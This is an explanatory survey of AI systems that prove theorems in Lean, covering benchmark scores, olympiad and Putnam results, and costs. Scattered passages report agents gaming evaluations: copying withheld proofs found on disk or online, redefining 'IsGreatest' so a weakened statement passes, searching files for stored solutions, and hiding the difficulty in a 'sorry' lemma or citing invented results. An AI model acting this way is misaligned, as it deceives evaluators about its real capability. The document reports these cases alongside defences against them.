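Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, both from April 2025, reason at length in words mixed with Lean code and then submit a complete proof, without an external search tree. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists miniF2F scores of 80.7% for Kimina-Prover and 88.9% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with up to 8,192 attempts per problem. These scores depend on the Lean checker, because without it someone would have to find the one valid proof among thousands of failures.

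DeepSeek's previous prover, from August 2024, used a tree search. It scored 63.5% with 32 searches of 6,400 generations each, which is 25 times as many samples as its successor, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, used. But the model also grew from 7 billion parameters to 671 billion, so the comparison is poor evidence that the tree search was unnecessary. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also kept some structure in its training, where its developers split theorems into subgoals and used the resulting proofs as the first examples for the model to imitate.

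Whole-proof generation was weak on harder problems at first. On AlphaProof's 189 held-out Putnam problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3% and Kimina-Prover 1.6%, while AlphaProof solved 27.9% using two TPU-minutes per problem. However, AlphaProof had undergone extensive specialised training, and the systems' run-time budgets differed.

Goedel-Prover-V2, from August 2025, added a repair loop in which the model uses Lean's error messages to correct its proof. ByteDance's Seed-Prover works through lemmas, smaller results used to prove the main theorem. Lean can check each lemma separately, so a mistake in one doesn't invalidate the others, and the system can reuse the lemmas that pass. Its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, was trained by reinforcement learning to call Lean and other tools while it works. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes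 this as training tool use directly into the model.

Two other systems plan in ordinary language before they write Lean. Harmonic's Aristotle sketches an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas and runs a tree search for their formal proofs. It uses a separate solver for geometry. In Hilbert, a general model plans the proof and splits the problem into pieces, which a specialised prover tries to prove. If a piece is still too hard, Hilbert splits it again. A version using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 99.2% on miniF2F.

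| System | Explicit parts at run time | Left to trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Lean after every tactic; tree search | Proposing tactics; estimating remaining steps |
| Kimina-Prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Lean on finished proofs | Planning and writing the whole proof |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Lean on finished proofs; repair loop | Planning, writing and correcting |
| Seed-Prover | Lean on lemmas; set rounds of revision | Choosing and proving lemmas |
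| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Lean and other tools on request | Proving, and deciding when to use a tool |
| Aristotle | Lean; tree search; geometry solver | Informal plan, lemmas and tactics |
| Hilbert | Lean; recursive splitting | Informal plan; proofs of the pieces |

All of them keep Lean's language and checker. They differ in how much of the search a programmer wrote by hand.

### Scores on miniF2F and PutnamBench

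Scores on miniF2F rose steadily before 2025. Jiang and colleagues list 29.2% in September 2021 and 68.4% in December 2024. By July 2025 Seed-Prover had solved 243 of the 244 test problems, so the benchmark was of almost no use for comparing later systems.

PutnamBench is harder. It now contains 672 Lean problems from the Putnam, a competition in which the median mark is typically zero. In July 2024, when the benchmark had 640 Lean problems, Tsoukalas (2024), one of its creators, reported that the methods tested had solved only one. The miniF2F scores in the table below come from Jiang and colleagues and the AlphaProof paper. Most of the PutnamBench totals come from the January 2026 copy of the leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). The later totals come from Lwin (2026), *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*.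 The dates show when each system or result appeared.

| Date | System | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kimina-Prover | 80.7% | 10 (7B version) |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 47 |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% | 329 |
| August 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 92.6% | 86 |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 99.2% | 462 |
| November 2025 | AlphaProof | 99.6% | 56.1% of 189 |
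| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | – | 581 |
| January 2026 | Aleph Prover | – | 668 |
| February 2026 | Minimal agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 365 |
| June 2026 | Goedel-Architect | – | 642 |
| August 2026 | Aleph Prover | – | 672 |
| By September 2026 | Forall with Claude Opus 5 | – | 672 |

The number of attempts behind these scores varies widely. Goedel-Prover-V2 made 184 attempts per PutnamBench problem, for example, while Hilbert averaged 1,840. Hilbert solved 462 problems, more than five times as many as Goedel-Prover-V2 alone, but both the tenfold increase in attempts and a strong general model for planning contributed to that gain.

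Small specialised provers have also become more efficient. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that scores 89.8% on miniF2F in 2,048 attempts, slightly better than DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is 168 times larger and made four times as many attempts. On PutnamBench, however, smaller models remain far behind. *Compile to Compress* (2026) reports that an improved 32-billion-parameter Goedel prover solved 110 problems, which it describes as the best result at that scale.

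### Specialised provers and general models

According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), five systems had reported perfect scores on PutnamBench by 30 September 2026. Four of them (Aleph Prover, Humanfia, NEAR AI's agent and Forall) used the version of the benchmark that supplies the final answer when a problem asks for one, leaving only the proof. The fifth, Midas Prover, solved all 672 problems without those answers.

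At least three of the five run on general models. Humanfia uses GPT-5.6 Sol, NEAR AI uses DeepSeek V4 and Forall uses Claude Opus 5. Logical Intelligence fine-tuned its more specialised Aleph Prover to prove properties of computer code, and found that it also did well on competition mathematics.

The general models improved quickly. The January 2026 leaderboard lists GPT-5 at 28 problems solved, with a budget of ten tool calls per problem. Around December 2025, G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* (2025) reported 213 proofs from its best simple recipe for coding agents. The minimal agent with Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 365, and Forall with Opus 5 reached 672. Each result used a different harness and budget, so the gains are not due to newer models alone.

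Specialised training no longer brings a higher score on PutnamBench, nor is it cheaper. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports an average cost of $73.98 per problem. Lwin's comparison lists $44.50 for Humanfia, $4.72 for Forall and $0.17 for NEAR AI's agent. Aleph Prover averaged about six hours and 2,538 calls to Lean per problem, while Forall took a median of 27 minutes and compiled its work about nine times on average. A call and a compilation may cover different amounts of code, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Forall's newer model needs much less trial and error.

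Claude Opus 5 may have seen solutions to the old problems in its training data, so its full marks on them are weaker evidence than they appear. Lwin blocked its access to reference solutions during the test but could not rule out earlier exposure. The block was needed because agents in some other evaluations had found the withheld proofs on disk or online and submitted near copies. AlphaProof scored lower, at 56.1%, but its developers removed Lean code from its pretraining data and kept the test problems out of later training.

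General models also do well at software verification, where a proof shows that a program behaves as intended. Lwin reports that Claude Code, a general coding agent, used Opus 5 to solve all 100 tasks taken from the VeriSoftBench benchmark, with no Lean-specific tools except the compiler. The specialised provers Aleph Prover and Aristotle have published scores of 94 and 69. The three results are not directly comparable, because the systems date from different times and the conditions of Aleph Prover's run are unknown.

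In September 2026, Axiom Math's specialised Axiom Prover ranked first on a harder test, lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, with 264 problems solved. But outside participants choose what to submit, so a missing solution may only mean that nobody tried. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, used Forall to complete both problems in the leaderboard's software track. One solution is about 28,600 lines of Lean, and a human operator gave strategic guidance.

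These results suggest that builders no longer need a hand-written tree search or a network trained only for Lean, at least on undergraduate competition problems. Because all the scores compared here count only proofs written in Lean, they do not show whether builders still need Lean itself, or how much better the same models might do if they could answer in English.

### The library and the translated statement

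Ju and colleagues note that every definition and lemma in a new Lean proof must ultimately rest on existing libraries. Lean's library, Mathlib, has more than 267,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions, but if a concept is missing, as many in olympiad geometry were in 2024, someone has to define it in Lean first. AlphaProof's developers point out that competition problems use a fixed set of known concepts, whereas research often requires new ones. They add that few academic groups could afford AlphaProof's training, and that days of computing per problem are too slow.

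The benchmark scores also apply only to problems that have already been translated correctly into Lean. AlphaProof's own translator got 60% of olympiad problems right, and the prover solved 58% of correctly stated ones at its largest compute budget. If the two successes were independent, the system would solve about 35% of problems stated in English. The estimate is 59% for algebra and 7% for combinatorics. These estimates are rough because a problem that is easy to translate may also be easy to prove, and today's translators are probably better. People struggle with translation too. After a full day, experts had not successfully translated one combinatorics problem from the 2024 olympiad into Lean.

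Even carefully prepared benchmarks contain errors. AlphaProof's developers corrected miniF2F statements that were false or had contradictory assumptions. Contradictory assumptions make a problem useless as a test because anything can be proved from them. Aleph Prover, which had the English text as well as the Lean version, found mistakes in 28 of PutnamBench's 672 problems (4%). Its developers checked the corrections by hand, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28.

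An agent can also change the meaning of a correct statement without changing its text. In Lean, `IsGreatest` means that a number belongs to a set and no member of the set is larger. Lwin gives the example of a submission that redefines the term to mean only that the number belongs to the set. The theorem looks the same and Lean accepts the proof, but any member of the set would now pass as the greatest. Forall therefore rejects new definitions that change the meaning of names in a statement, and a second session of the model reviews each proof without seeing how the first one found it. However, the reviewer belongs to the same model family as the prover, so both may miss the same errors.

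People cannot always follow a proof that Lean has checked. AlphaProof's two-step proof of an inequality is clear to a reader who knows Lean's library, but many of its longer proofs are dense strings of commands with variables named `and`. Aleph Prover's solutions average 924 lines, and the longest has 7,598.

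## Contests taken by formal and natural-language systems

Lean benchmarks leave out systems that write their proofs in English, so comparing these systems with formal ones requires exams that both have taken. The IMO has six problems worth seven points each, which students attempt in two sessions of four and a half hours each. The Putnam has twelve problems. A computer checks formal proofs, but someone has to grade proofs written in natural language.

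### The olympiads of 2024 and 2025

The best published result in July 2024 came from two formal systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). They solved the hardest problem, which only five students solved, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. After people translated the problems into formal language by hand, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, while AlphaProof took up to three days on the others. The company also tried a natural-language system on the same problems and called its results promising, but gave no score.

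A year later the company entered the olympiad with a system that worked in natural language. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Gemini Deep Think, which explores several solutions in parallel, solved five problems for 35 points. It worked from the official problem statements and finished within the students' time limit. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that the model had the same time limit and no tools or internet access. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that IMO coordinators graded Gemini's proofs, while former medallists graded OpenAI's.

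Formal systems did about as well on the same exam. Harmonic's Aristotle proved five of the problems in Lean, and ByteDance's system proved four. However, the mathematician Emily Riehl notes in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that someone had to rewrite the questions for these systems, and that they still needed days to solve them.

Translating a problem into Lean can also make it easier if the Lean version includes the answer, as one version of PutnamBench does. Myers (2025) observes in *IMO 2025 problem statements* that all five non-geometry problems in 2025 asked entrants to determine an answer. In *Harmonic*, a forum thread started by Meiburg (2025), Myers asked whether Aristotle had received the answers, as Harmonic's video seemed to show. AlphaProof had worked out its own answers in 2024. Myers also published Lean versions of the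 2025 problems and argued that formal entrants who don't use a common version deserve criticism for avoiding comparison.

The 2025 IMO was a poor test for separating strong systems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond any system. This may understate the difficulty of the five. In a parallel test that Riehl describes, five publicly available models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, produced no complete solutions. Yet Ju and colleagues report that a hand-written loop of checking and revision solved five of the six problems with models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. That loop had no formal proof checker, so some of a harness's benefit in Lean may come from repeated attempts rather than from Lean.

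### The Putnam exam of December 2025

Axiom received the Putnam problems from an official proctor as each half of the exam began. Its AxiomProver proved eight of the twelve in Lean by the end of the exam and the other four over the following days, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all twelve. Liu (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, stresses that the agent runs on general models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2), whereas AxiomProver relies on specialised training. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven.

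Natural-language results on this contest are harder to compare. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* credits Nomos with top results. Nomos combines a specially trained model with a harness that generates solutions in parallel, scores them and consolidates the best. "Top results" does not specify how many of the twelve problems Nomos solved, so the system cannot be ranked against the Lean systems.

AxiomProver's success also weakens the case that Lean is unsuitable for combinatorics and geometry. It solved a problem about a combinatorial game and another about circles in the plane, without a geometry engine. Its developers had thought both were out of reach, and they still expect a typical problem in either field to be hard to formalise.

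### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, announced perfect scores of 42 on that year's olympiad. Companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit within a time limit, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human intervention and that the organisers graded the solutions. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's entry, dots-note-3.0, is a language model, the lightest in a family of three.

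Huawei's entry at IMO 2026 was an agent system built on its openPangu 2.0 Pro model. *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* mentions "tool collaboration", which could mean anything from a calculator to the Lean proof assistant, so it is unclear whether the result was end-to-end.

NVIDIA's official entry, based on its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, is much better documented. It scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, using only natural language. Its developers also used language models instead of Lean to judge proofs during its extra training for olympiads. Google disclosed less about Gemini's training in 2025. Luong and Lockhart mention reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, which may or may not have included formal proofs.

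Formal systems also reached full marks in 2026, but outside the official contest. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes HOA, a harness in which one model session writes a Lean proof, another reviews it, and a separate program checks it against a trusted statement. HOA proved all six problems with GPT-5.6 Sol, and again with the open model Kimi K3. It used Lean statements that Axiom had already prepared. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to Axiom's system and to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 points.

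| Exam | System | Form of proof | Solved | Points | Time | Translator | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal | 4 of 6 | 28 | Up to 3 days | People | Two mathematicians |
| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | English | 5 of 6 | 35 | Exam time | None | IMO coordinators |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI model | English | 5 of 6 | 35 | Exam time | None | Former medallists |
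| IMO 2025 | Aristotle | Lean | 5 of 6 | – | Days | – | Lean |
| IMO 2025 | ByteDance | Lean | 4 of 6 | – | Days | – | Lean |
| Putnam 2025 | AxiomProver | Lean | 12 of 12 | – | 8 in exam time, 4 later | – | Lean |
| Putnam 2025 | Numina-Lean-Agent | Lean | 12 of 12 | – | – | – | Lean |
| Putnam 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | Lean | 11 of 12 | – | – | – | Lean |
| IMO 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | Written, tools unclear | 6 of 6 | 42 | Set limit | – | IMO organisers |
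| IMO 2026 | Huawei's agent | Tools unclear | 6 of 6 | 42 | Set limit | – | IMO organisers |
| IMO 2026 | Nemotron | English | 4 of 6 | 30 | Exam time | None | IMO graders |
| IMO 2026 | HOA | Lean | 6 of 6 | 42 | After the contest | Axiom | Lean |

### Partial credit and complete proofs

Nemotron's gold medal depended on partial credit. It received full marks for four problems and one point each for the other two. Counting only complete solutions, it would have scored 28, the same as AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 in 2024. The gold-medal cutoff was 29 in both years, so one more point for a partial solution would have given the 2024 systems gold, but incomplete proofs receive no credit in Lean.

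A complete proof in Lean can also take far more work than one in English. Problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam asks which patterns of rises and falls fit the most orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. For n = 3, the pattern "up, down" fits two orderings (1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1), while "up, up" fits only 1, 2, 3. Axiom's mathematicians and AxiomProver both thought of cutting each ordering at its largest or smallest number. The numbers on the two sides can be arranged independently, which gives a formula for longer patterns in terms of shorter ones. People can sketch this argument in a couple of paragraphs, but AxiomProver needed 2,054 lines and 518 minutes because Lean requires a proof of every special case, such as a cut at the end of the list.

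The extra work of formalizing a proof doesn't always make a problem harder for a machine. Nearly all of Axiom's mathematicians failed to solve problem A6, but AxiomProver solved it in 588 lines. Conversely, one of the mathematicians solved B4 with a picture, while AxiomProver used 1,061 lines of case analysis.

Natural-language and formal proofs each have a drawback for people who want to inspect the reasoning. The IMO's president said that graders found Gemini's 2025 proofs clear and mostly easy to follow, but someone still had to check them for errors. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* emphasises that its formal proofs needed no human checking. But Axiom's mathematicians had to draw the diagram themselves to understand their system's proof about circles.

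Formal entrants also need to check that the translation into formal language is accurate. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that combines written reasoning with Lean. For the 2026 olympiad, its developers added a final judge that compared the original problem and the written argument with the Lean statement and proof. They counted a solution as complete only if it passed both Lean and this judge.

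### What grading without Lean costs

Nemotron needed a substitute for a proof checker, so it used language models to judge its proofs. For each problem, it first generated 384 candidate proofs, and the models judged each one 16 times, for a total of up to 6,144 judgments. It accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave full marks. If none passed, it revised the best candidates and tried again.

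This panel still overestimated the final submissions, giving them a total of roughly 32 points, while the official graders awarded 30. A separate group of model judges also gave roughly 32. The whole discrepancy came from Problems 3 and 6. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* attributes it to a blind spot that the judges shared, in which case adding more judges of the same kind would not help.

The same problem affects claims about cheap gold medals. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points on the 2026 problems for about 12 cents, roughly 1/140 of what Claude Fable 5 cost. Model judges graded the proofs, and if they overscored as much as Nemotron's did, the true score would be 28, just below gold.

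*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) graded written proofs more strictly, giving each solution seven points if the argument was complete and zero otherwise. Three former medallists reviewed the model judges' assessments. Claude Fable 5 solved all six 2026 problems. Switching GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI's own coding agent to AutoFyn's harness raised its score by 2.0 points, so it scored at most 40 out of 42 in OpenAI's agent. The same model proved all six problems in Lean with HOA, so requiring Lean did not prevent it from reaching full marks. But HOA also provided a reviewer, a library of earlier proofs and problems that Axiom had already translated, so this is not a matched comparison.

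### Unequal budgets and small exams

Most contest entrants do not disclose how much computing they use. IMO president Gregor Dolinar said in 2025 that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used or whether humans were involved. Riehl says that systems often generate many solutions and submit the best, like a group of students who work separately and then choose one answer.

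Nemotron and AxiomProver are exceptions because their developers published token counts. Nemotron had generated about 707 million tokens by the time it found its six submitted proofs, or 118 million per problem. It eventually used 2.31 billion tokens and 4,800 GPU-hours. By Axiom's figures, AxiomProver used about 105 million tokens to solve the twelve Putnam problems, or nearly 9 million per problem. Lean may save tokens by rejecting bad proofs immediately, but the counts aren't directly comparable because the exams differ and a large model uses more compute per token than a small one.

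Published times can also mislead. Axiom lists 354 minutes for problem B5, which AxiomProver solved during the exam, although each half of the Putnam lasts 180 minutes. The figure probably adds up the time spent by several agents running in parallel.

The slowdown from using a general proof language is clearer in geometry. Shen and colleagues report that MechGeo took about 82 minutes to prove the 2026 olympiad's geometry problem in Lean, over 250 times as long as AlphaGeometry 2 spent on the 2024 one. Differences in the problems and hardware could explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it.

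Six problems are also too few to rank similar systems. If successes are independent, a system that solves 65% of olympiad problems would solve at least five of six about 32% of the time, and one that solves 80% would solve fewer than five about 35% of the time. The 2025 results, in which ByteDance solved four problems and Harmonic five, are therefore weak evidence that Harmonic had the better prover.

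The grading of AI solutions in 2025 was less orderly than the label "official" would lead readers to expect. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to assess solutions on the spot. Students' marks, by contrast, come from confidential marking schemes and discussion among coordinators. Luong and Lockhart maintain that the coordinators judged Gemini's proofs by the same criteria as the students'.

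### Was the formal route overtaken in 2025?

Willison, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, considered Gemini's result much more impressive than Google's 2024 result because one model had finished on time without manual translation. Natural-language systems overtook formal ones in speed and convenience in 2025, but not in the number of problems solved. Harmonic presented its five Lean proofs on 28 July 2025, nine days after OpenAI announced its result.

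The labs' priorities also affected the comparison. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by Willison, said the IMO had invited the company to take a formal version of the exam, but it declined because it was working on general reasoning "without the constraints of Lean". Google also entered Gemini in natural language, so the 2025 contest did not show what either company's strongest models could have done in Lean.

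Later results suggest that Lean does not limit which competition problems a system can solve. Numina-Lean-Agent and HOA use general models to write Lean, so they benefit from many of the same advances as natural-language systems. Lean systems are still at a disadvantage in time and preparation. AxiomProver finished a third of its Putnam proofs after the exam, and HOA achieved its perfect olympiad score after the contest, on problems that Axiom had already translated into Lean.

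## Experiments that hold the proof checker fixed and vary the search

The olympiad and Putnam results compare proofs in Lean with proofs in English. Another set of experiments checks every proof in Lean and compares ways of finding it. Some systems add a purpose-built search to a general language model. Others let the model edit a file, read Lean's error messages and try again. The most useful tests use open problems, since models cannot have memorised unpublished solutions.

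Two collections supply most of these problems. One is an online catalogue of more than 1,200 of the questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators posed. The other is the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database in which contributors describe sequences of whole numbers and record conjectures about them.

### How AlphaProof Nexus searches

AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind published in May 2026, has the most elaborate search of these systems. It works on partial proofs, which Lean allows through a placeholder called `sorry`. For example:

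```
theorem goal (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  have h1 : Even (n ^ 2) := by sorry
  exact h1.add h
```

Lean accepts the last line and warns only that the file still contains a `sorry`. One subgoal remains to be proved, that n² is even. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) calls such a file a proof sketch.

The full version of Nexus runs ten agents in parallel, all using the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro and sharing a population of sketches. Each agent receives one sketch to improve and two others to draw on. It can make up to 90 edits, and Lean compiles the file after each one. It can also send subgoals up to five times to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. Nexus uses AlphaProof's low-compute tree search, without test-time training. A shared cache stores every subgoal that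 AlphaProof has settled, so an agent that sends an identical subgoal gets the result at once. The edited sketch joins the population if it compiles and leaves the original theorem unchanged.

The idea of an evolving population comes from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs. AlphaEvolve can measure how well each program performs, but a proof is either complete or not. Nexus therefore has a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rank seven sketches at a time by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and converts the rankings into Elo ratings like those of chess players. From the 64 sketches with the highest ratings, it picks the one with the highest value of

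q + 0.2 · √(ΣV) / (v + 1),

where q is the rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, v is the number of times the system has already picked this sketch, and ΣV is the number of picks for all 64. After 100 picks, a sketch that no agent has tried gets a bonus of 2, while one that agents have tried nine times gets 0.2. The formula resembles the one in AlphaProof's tree search, but it chooses between whole sketches instead of single tactics.

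Erdős problem 125 shows how the agent and AlphaProof work together. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem asks whether the numbers formed by adding a member of A to a member of B have positive lower density, which roughly means that they make up at least some fixed, nonzero share of the whole numbers up to any large limit. In an example run that Tsoukalas and colleagues print, the agent guessed that this density is zero and wrote a proof sketch. AlphaProof settled the easier subgoals but failed on the central one. The agent then used the fact that some powers of 3 lie close to powers of 4 to break that subgoal into smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof proved them all.

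The full agent attempted all 353 Erdős problems that had Lean versions in February 2026 and solved nine, or 2.5%. It also proved 44 of 492 OEIS conjectures (9%), which Gemini had translated into Lean. When it failed, it often put the entire difficulty into one lemma, marked `sorry`, that restated the theorem. Telling it not to do this didn't help. Other proof sketches relied on "known results" that the model had made up. Lean rejects both as proofs, whereas a human referee could miss an invented citation in an English argument.

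### The simple agent on the same problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested three reduced versions of Nexus. The basic agent has only the model and Lean. Its copies share nothing, and each records what it has learned in comments in its own file. The second version adds AlphaProof, and the third adds the population but not AlphaProof. The table gives success rates on six of the nine solved problems. For the first two versions, a success means at least one of ten independent attempts found a proof. For the others, it means a run with ten cooperating agents found one.

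| Erdős problem | Basic | With AlphaProof | With population | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 12(ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 26 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |

The basic agent proved all nine problems at least once, and it matched or beat the full agent on every problem in the table except 125. This is surprisingly good, since the problems were chosen because the full agent had solved them, which excluded any problem that only the basic agent could have solved.

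Each percentage comes from only ten runs or groups. The difference between five successes and one on problem 125 could be chance (p is about 0.14 in Fisher's exact test), but the difference between eight and one on problem 152 probably isn't (p is about 0.005). The population does not help on its own in any row. It may help when combined with AlphaProof on problem 125, but the samples are too small to be sure.

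The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the simpler ones on problems 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the rest. Tsoukalas and colleagues conclude that the full agent has an advantage on the hardest problems for now, but that this advantage may shrink as models improve.

Neither the search nor the specialised prover could replace a strong general model. On its own, AlphaProof solved none of the nine problems with about 64 TPU hours for each. The basic agent also solved none with either of two smaller Gemini models, even when one of them had AlphaProof as a tool.

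### h1 and the shared Erdős problems

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (October 2026), a group mostly at Meta, took the simple approach further in *h1*. The paper's title refers to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that general methods that use more computing eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. The group ask whether this now holds for the search procedures around Lean.

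The h1 harness gives one model one Lean file to edit. After every edit, the model receives Lean's errors and the remaining goals. It can also choose when to search the library, look up definitions and test fragments of code. When it submits the file, a separate program called SafeVerify compares the proof with the original statement. If SafeVerify rejects the proof, another language model call condenses the attempt into notes, and work continues from the current file until a proof passes or the money runs out.

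h1 has no population, raters, parallel agents or shared cache, and it doesn't call AlphaProof. The model can still divide a proof into lemmas, but nothing in the harness requires it to.

Moalla and colleagues made 16 runs of h1 on each of the six problems in the table above. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model as Nexus, and blocked internet access. As in the Nexus paper, the costs below count only searches that ended in a proof.

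| System | Success on five problems | Mean cost per success | Success with problem 125 included |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 | 68.8% |
| Basic Nexus, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 | 63.4% |
| Full Nexus, one run | 76.0% | $317 | 71.7% |

h1 had the highest success rate and the lowest cost on the five problems in Moalla and colleagues' cost comparison. They left out the sixth, problem 125, because all 16 attempts with h1 failed, and a system with no successes has no cost per success. That is a sound reason, but it removes the only problem on which the full version of Nexus did better than the simpler h1. Across all six problems, the full version is slightly ahead.

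All 16 failures on problem 125 ended in timeouts because Lean took too long to process what the model had written and the harness could not recover. By default, h1 allows 10 minutes for a fragment of code and 20 for the working file. Moalla and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the interface to Lean. They may be right, since a timeout doesn't show that the model lacked the right idea. But the basic Nexus agent succeeded in only one group of ten on this problem, so h1 might have struggled even with a better interface. For someone choosing between the two systems today, the timeouts still count as failures.

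Some of h1's lead over basic Nexus may also come from tuning on the test problems. The h1 team adjusted its instructions to the model after watching it waste effort, for instance by searching the computer's files for a stored solution. The team also compared prompts on these same six problems. One attempt with the detailed prompts, which tell the model never to give up on the grounds that a problem is open, did better than six attempts with one-line prompts.

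### Why cost per success can mislead

Suppose two systems each attempt the same ten problems. System A solves eight, at $100 per attempt. System B solves two, at $60 per success and $100 per failure.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 8 | 2 |
| Mean cost of a successful attempt | $100 | $60 |
| Total spending | $1,000 | $920 |
| Total spending per solved problem | $125 | $460 |

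B costs nearly four times as much per solved problem when all attempts are counted, though it seems 40% cheaper if we count only successful ones. The usual measure leaves out failed attempts, so it understates the cost of a system that solves a few easy problems quickly and spends heavily on the rest.

Including failed attempts raises h1's average spending on the five Erdős problems from $121 to $138 per attempt, or about $167 per proof at its 82.5% success rate. We can't make the same correction for Nexus because Tsoukalas and colleagues did not publish the cost of its failed runs. Their figures also leave out AlphaProof, which they estimate at about $60 per problem. The exact ratio between h1's $121 and Nexus's $317 therefore means little, but the correction is unlikely to change which system costs less, since their success rates on the five problems are fairly similar.

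The correction matters much more for the search through all 353 Erdős problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues give a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem but acknowledge that this is not the full cost of discovery. At $300 per attempt, the whole search would have cost about $106,000, or $11,800 for each of the nine solutions. The true figure may well be higher, since the agent could run up to 3,000 editing sessions before giving up on a problem.

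h1's own results contain a similar case. FormalQualBench is a set of 23 theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. With Claude Opus 4.7 and no time limit, h1 proved nine at an average of $43.92 per success. MerLean, a harness that repeatedly splits a theorem into lemmas, used the same model to prove ten at $118.35. The extra theorem was a result in group theory, which MerLean proved in a little over three hours by dividing it into 32 parts. Moalla and colleagues made eleven attempts at it with h1, which all failed and together cost $6,000. None of that money is in the $43.92.

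Counting failures also changes how one should divide a budget. On the five Erdős problems, one long attempt with h1 reached an 82.5% success rate for $138, while three parallel attempts cost $202 to reach at least that rate. With more money, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than a single one could. The best split varies by problem and is hard to know beforehand.

### OEIS Open

The second shared test set shows a much larger gap in favour of simple agents, though the gap is harder to interpret. *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave newer models with ordinary tools the 492 conjectures that Nexus had attempted. Each agent had a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed its remaining budget. Its computer had Lean, Python and the algebra system SageMath, but no network access. The agent had one attempt, with a limit of $50, to prove or disprove each conjecture.

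Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of the conjectures (147), GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%, while Nexus settled 9% (44). On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with the spending limit raised to $200, Claude Fable 5 settled 44%. The share settled rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending and had not levelled off at $200.

One of the conjectures, from 2025, is that the remainders when 1², 2², …, n² are divided by n never add up to more than (n² − 1)/2. For n = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, and the bound is 12. An agent proved the conjecture for $86. Other conjectures were false, and some of the counterexamples were very large. In 2013 the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun proposed a bound on how many numbers of the form 2^k − k are needed to cover all remainders modulo n. An agent disproved it with n = 550,172.

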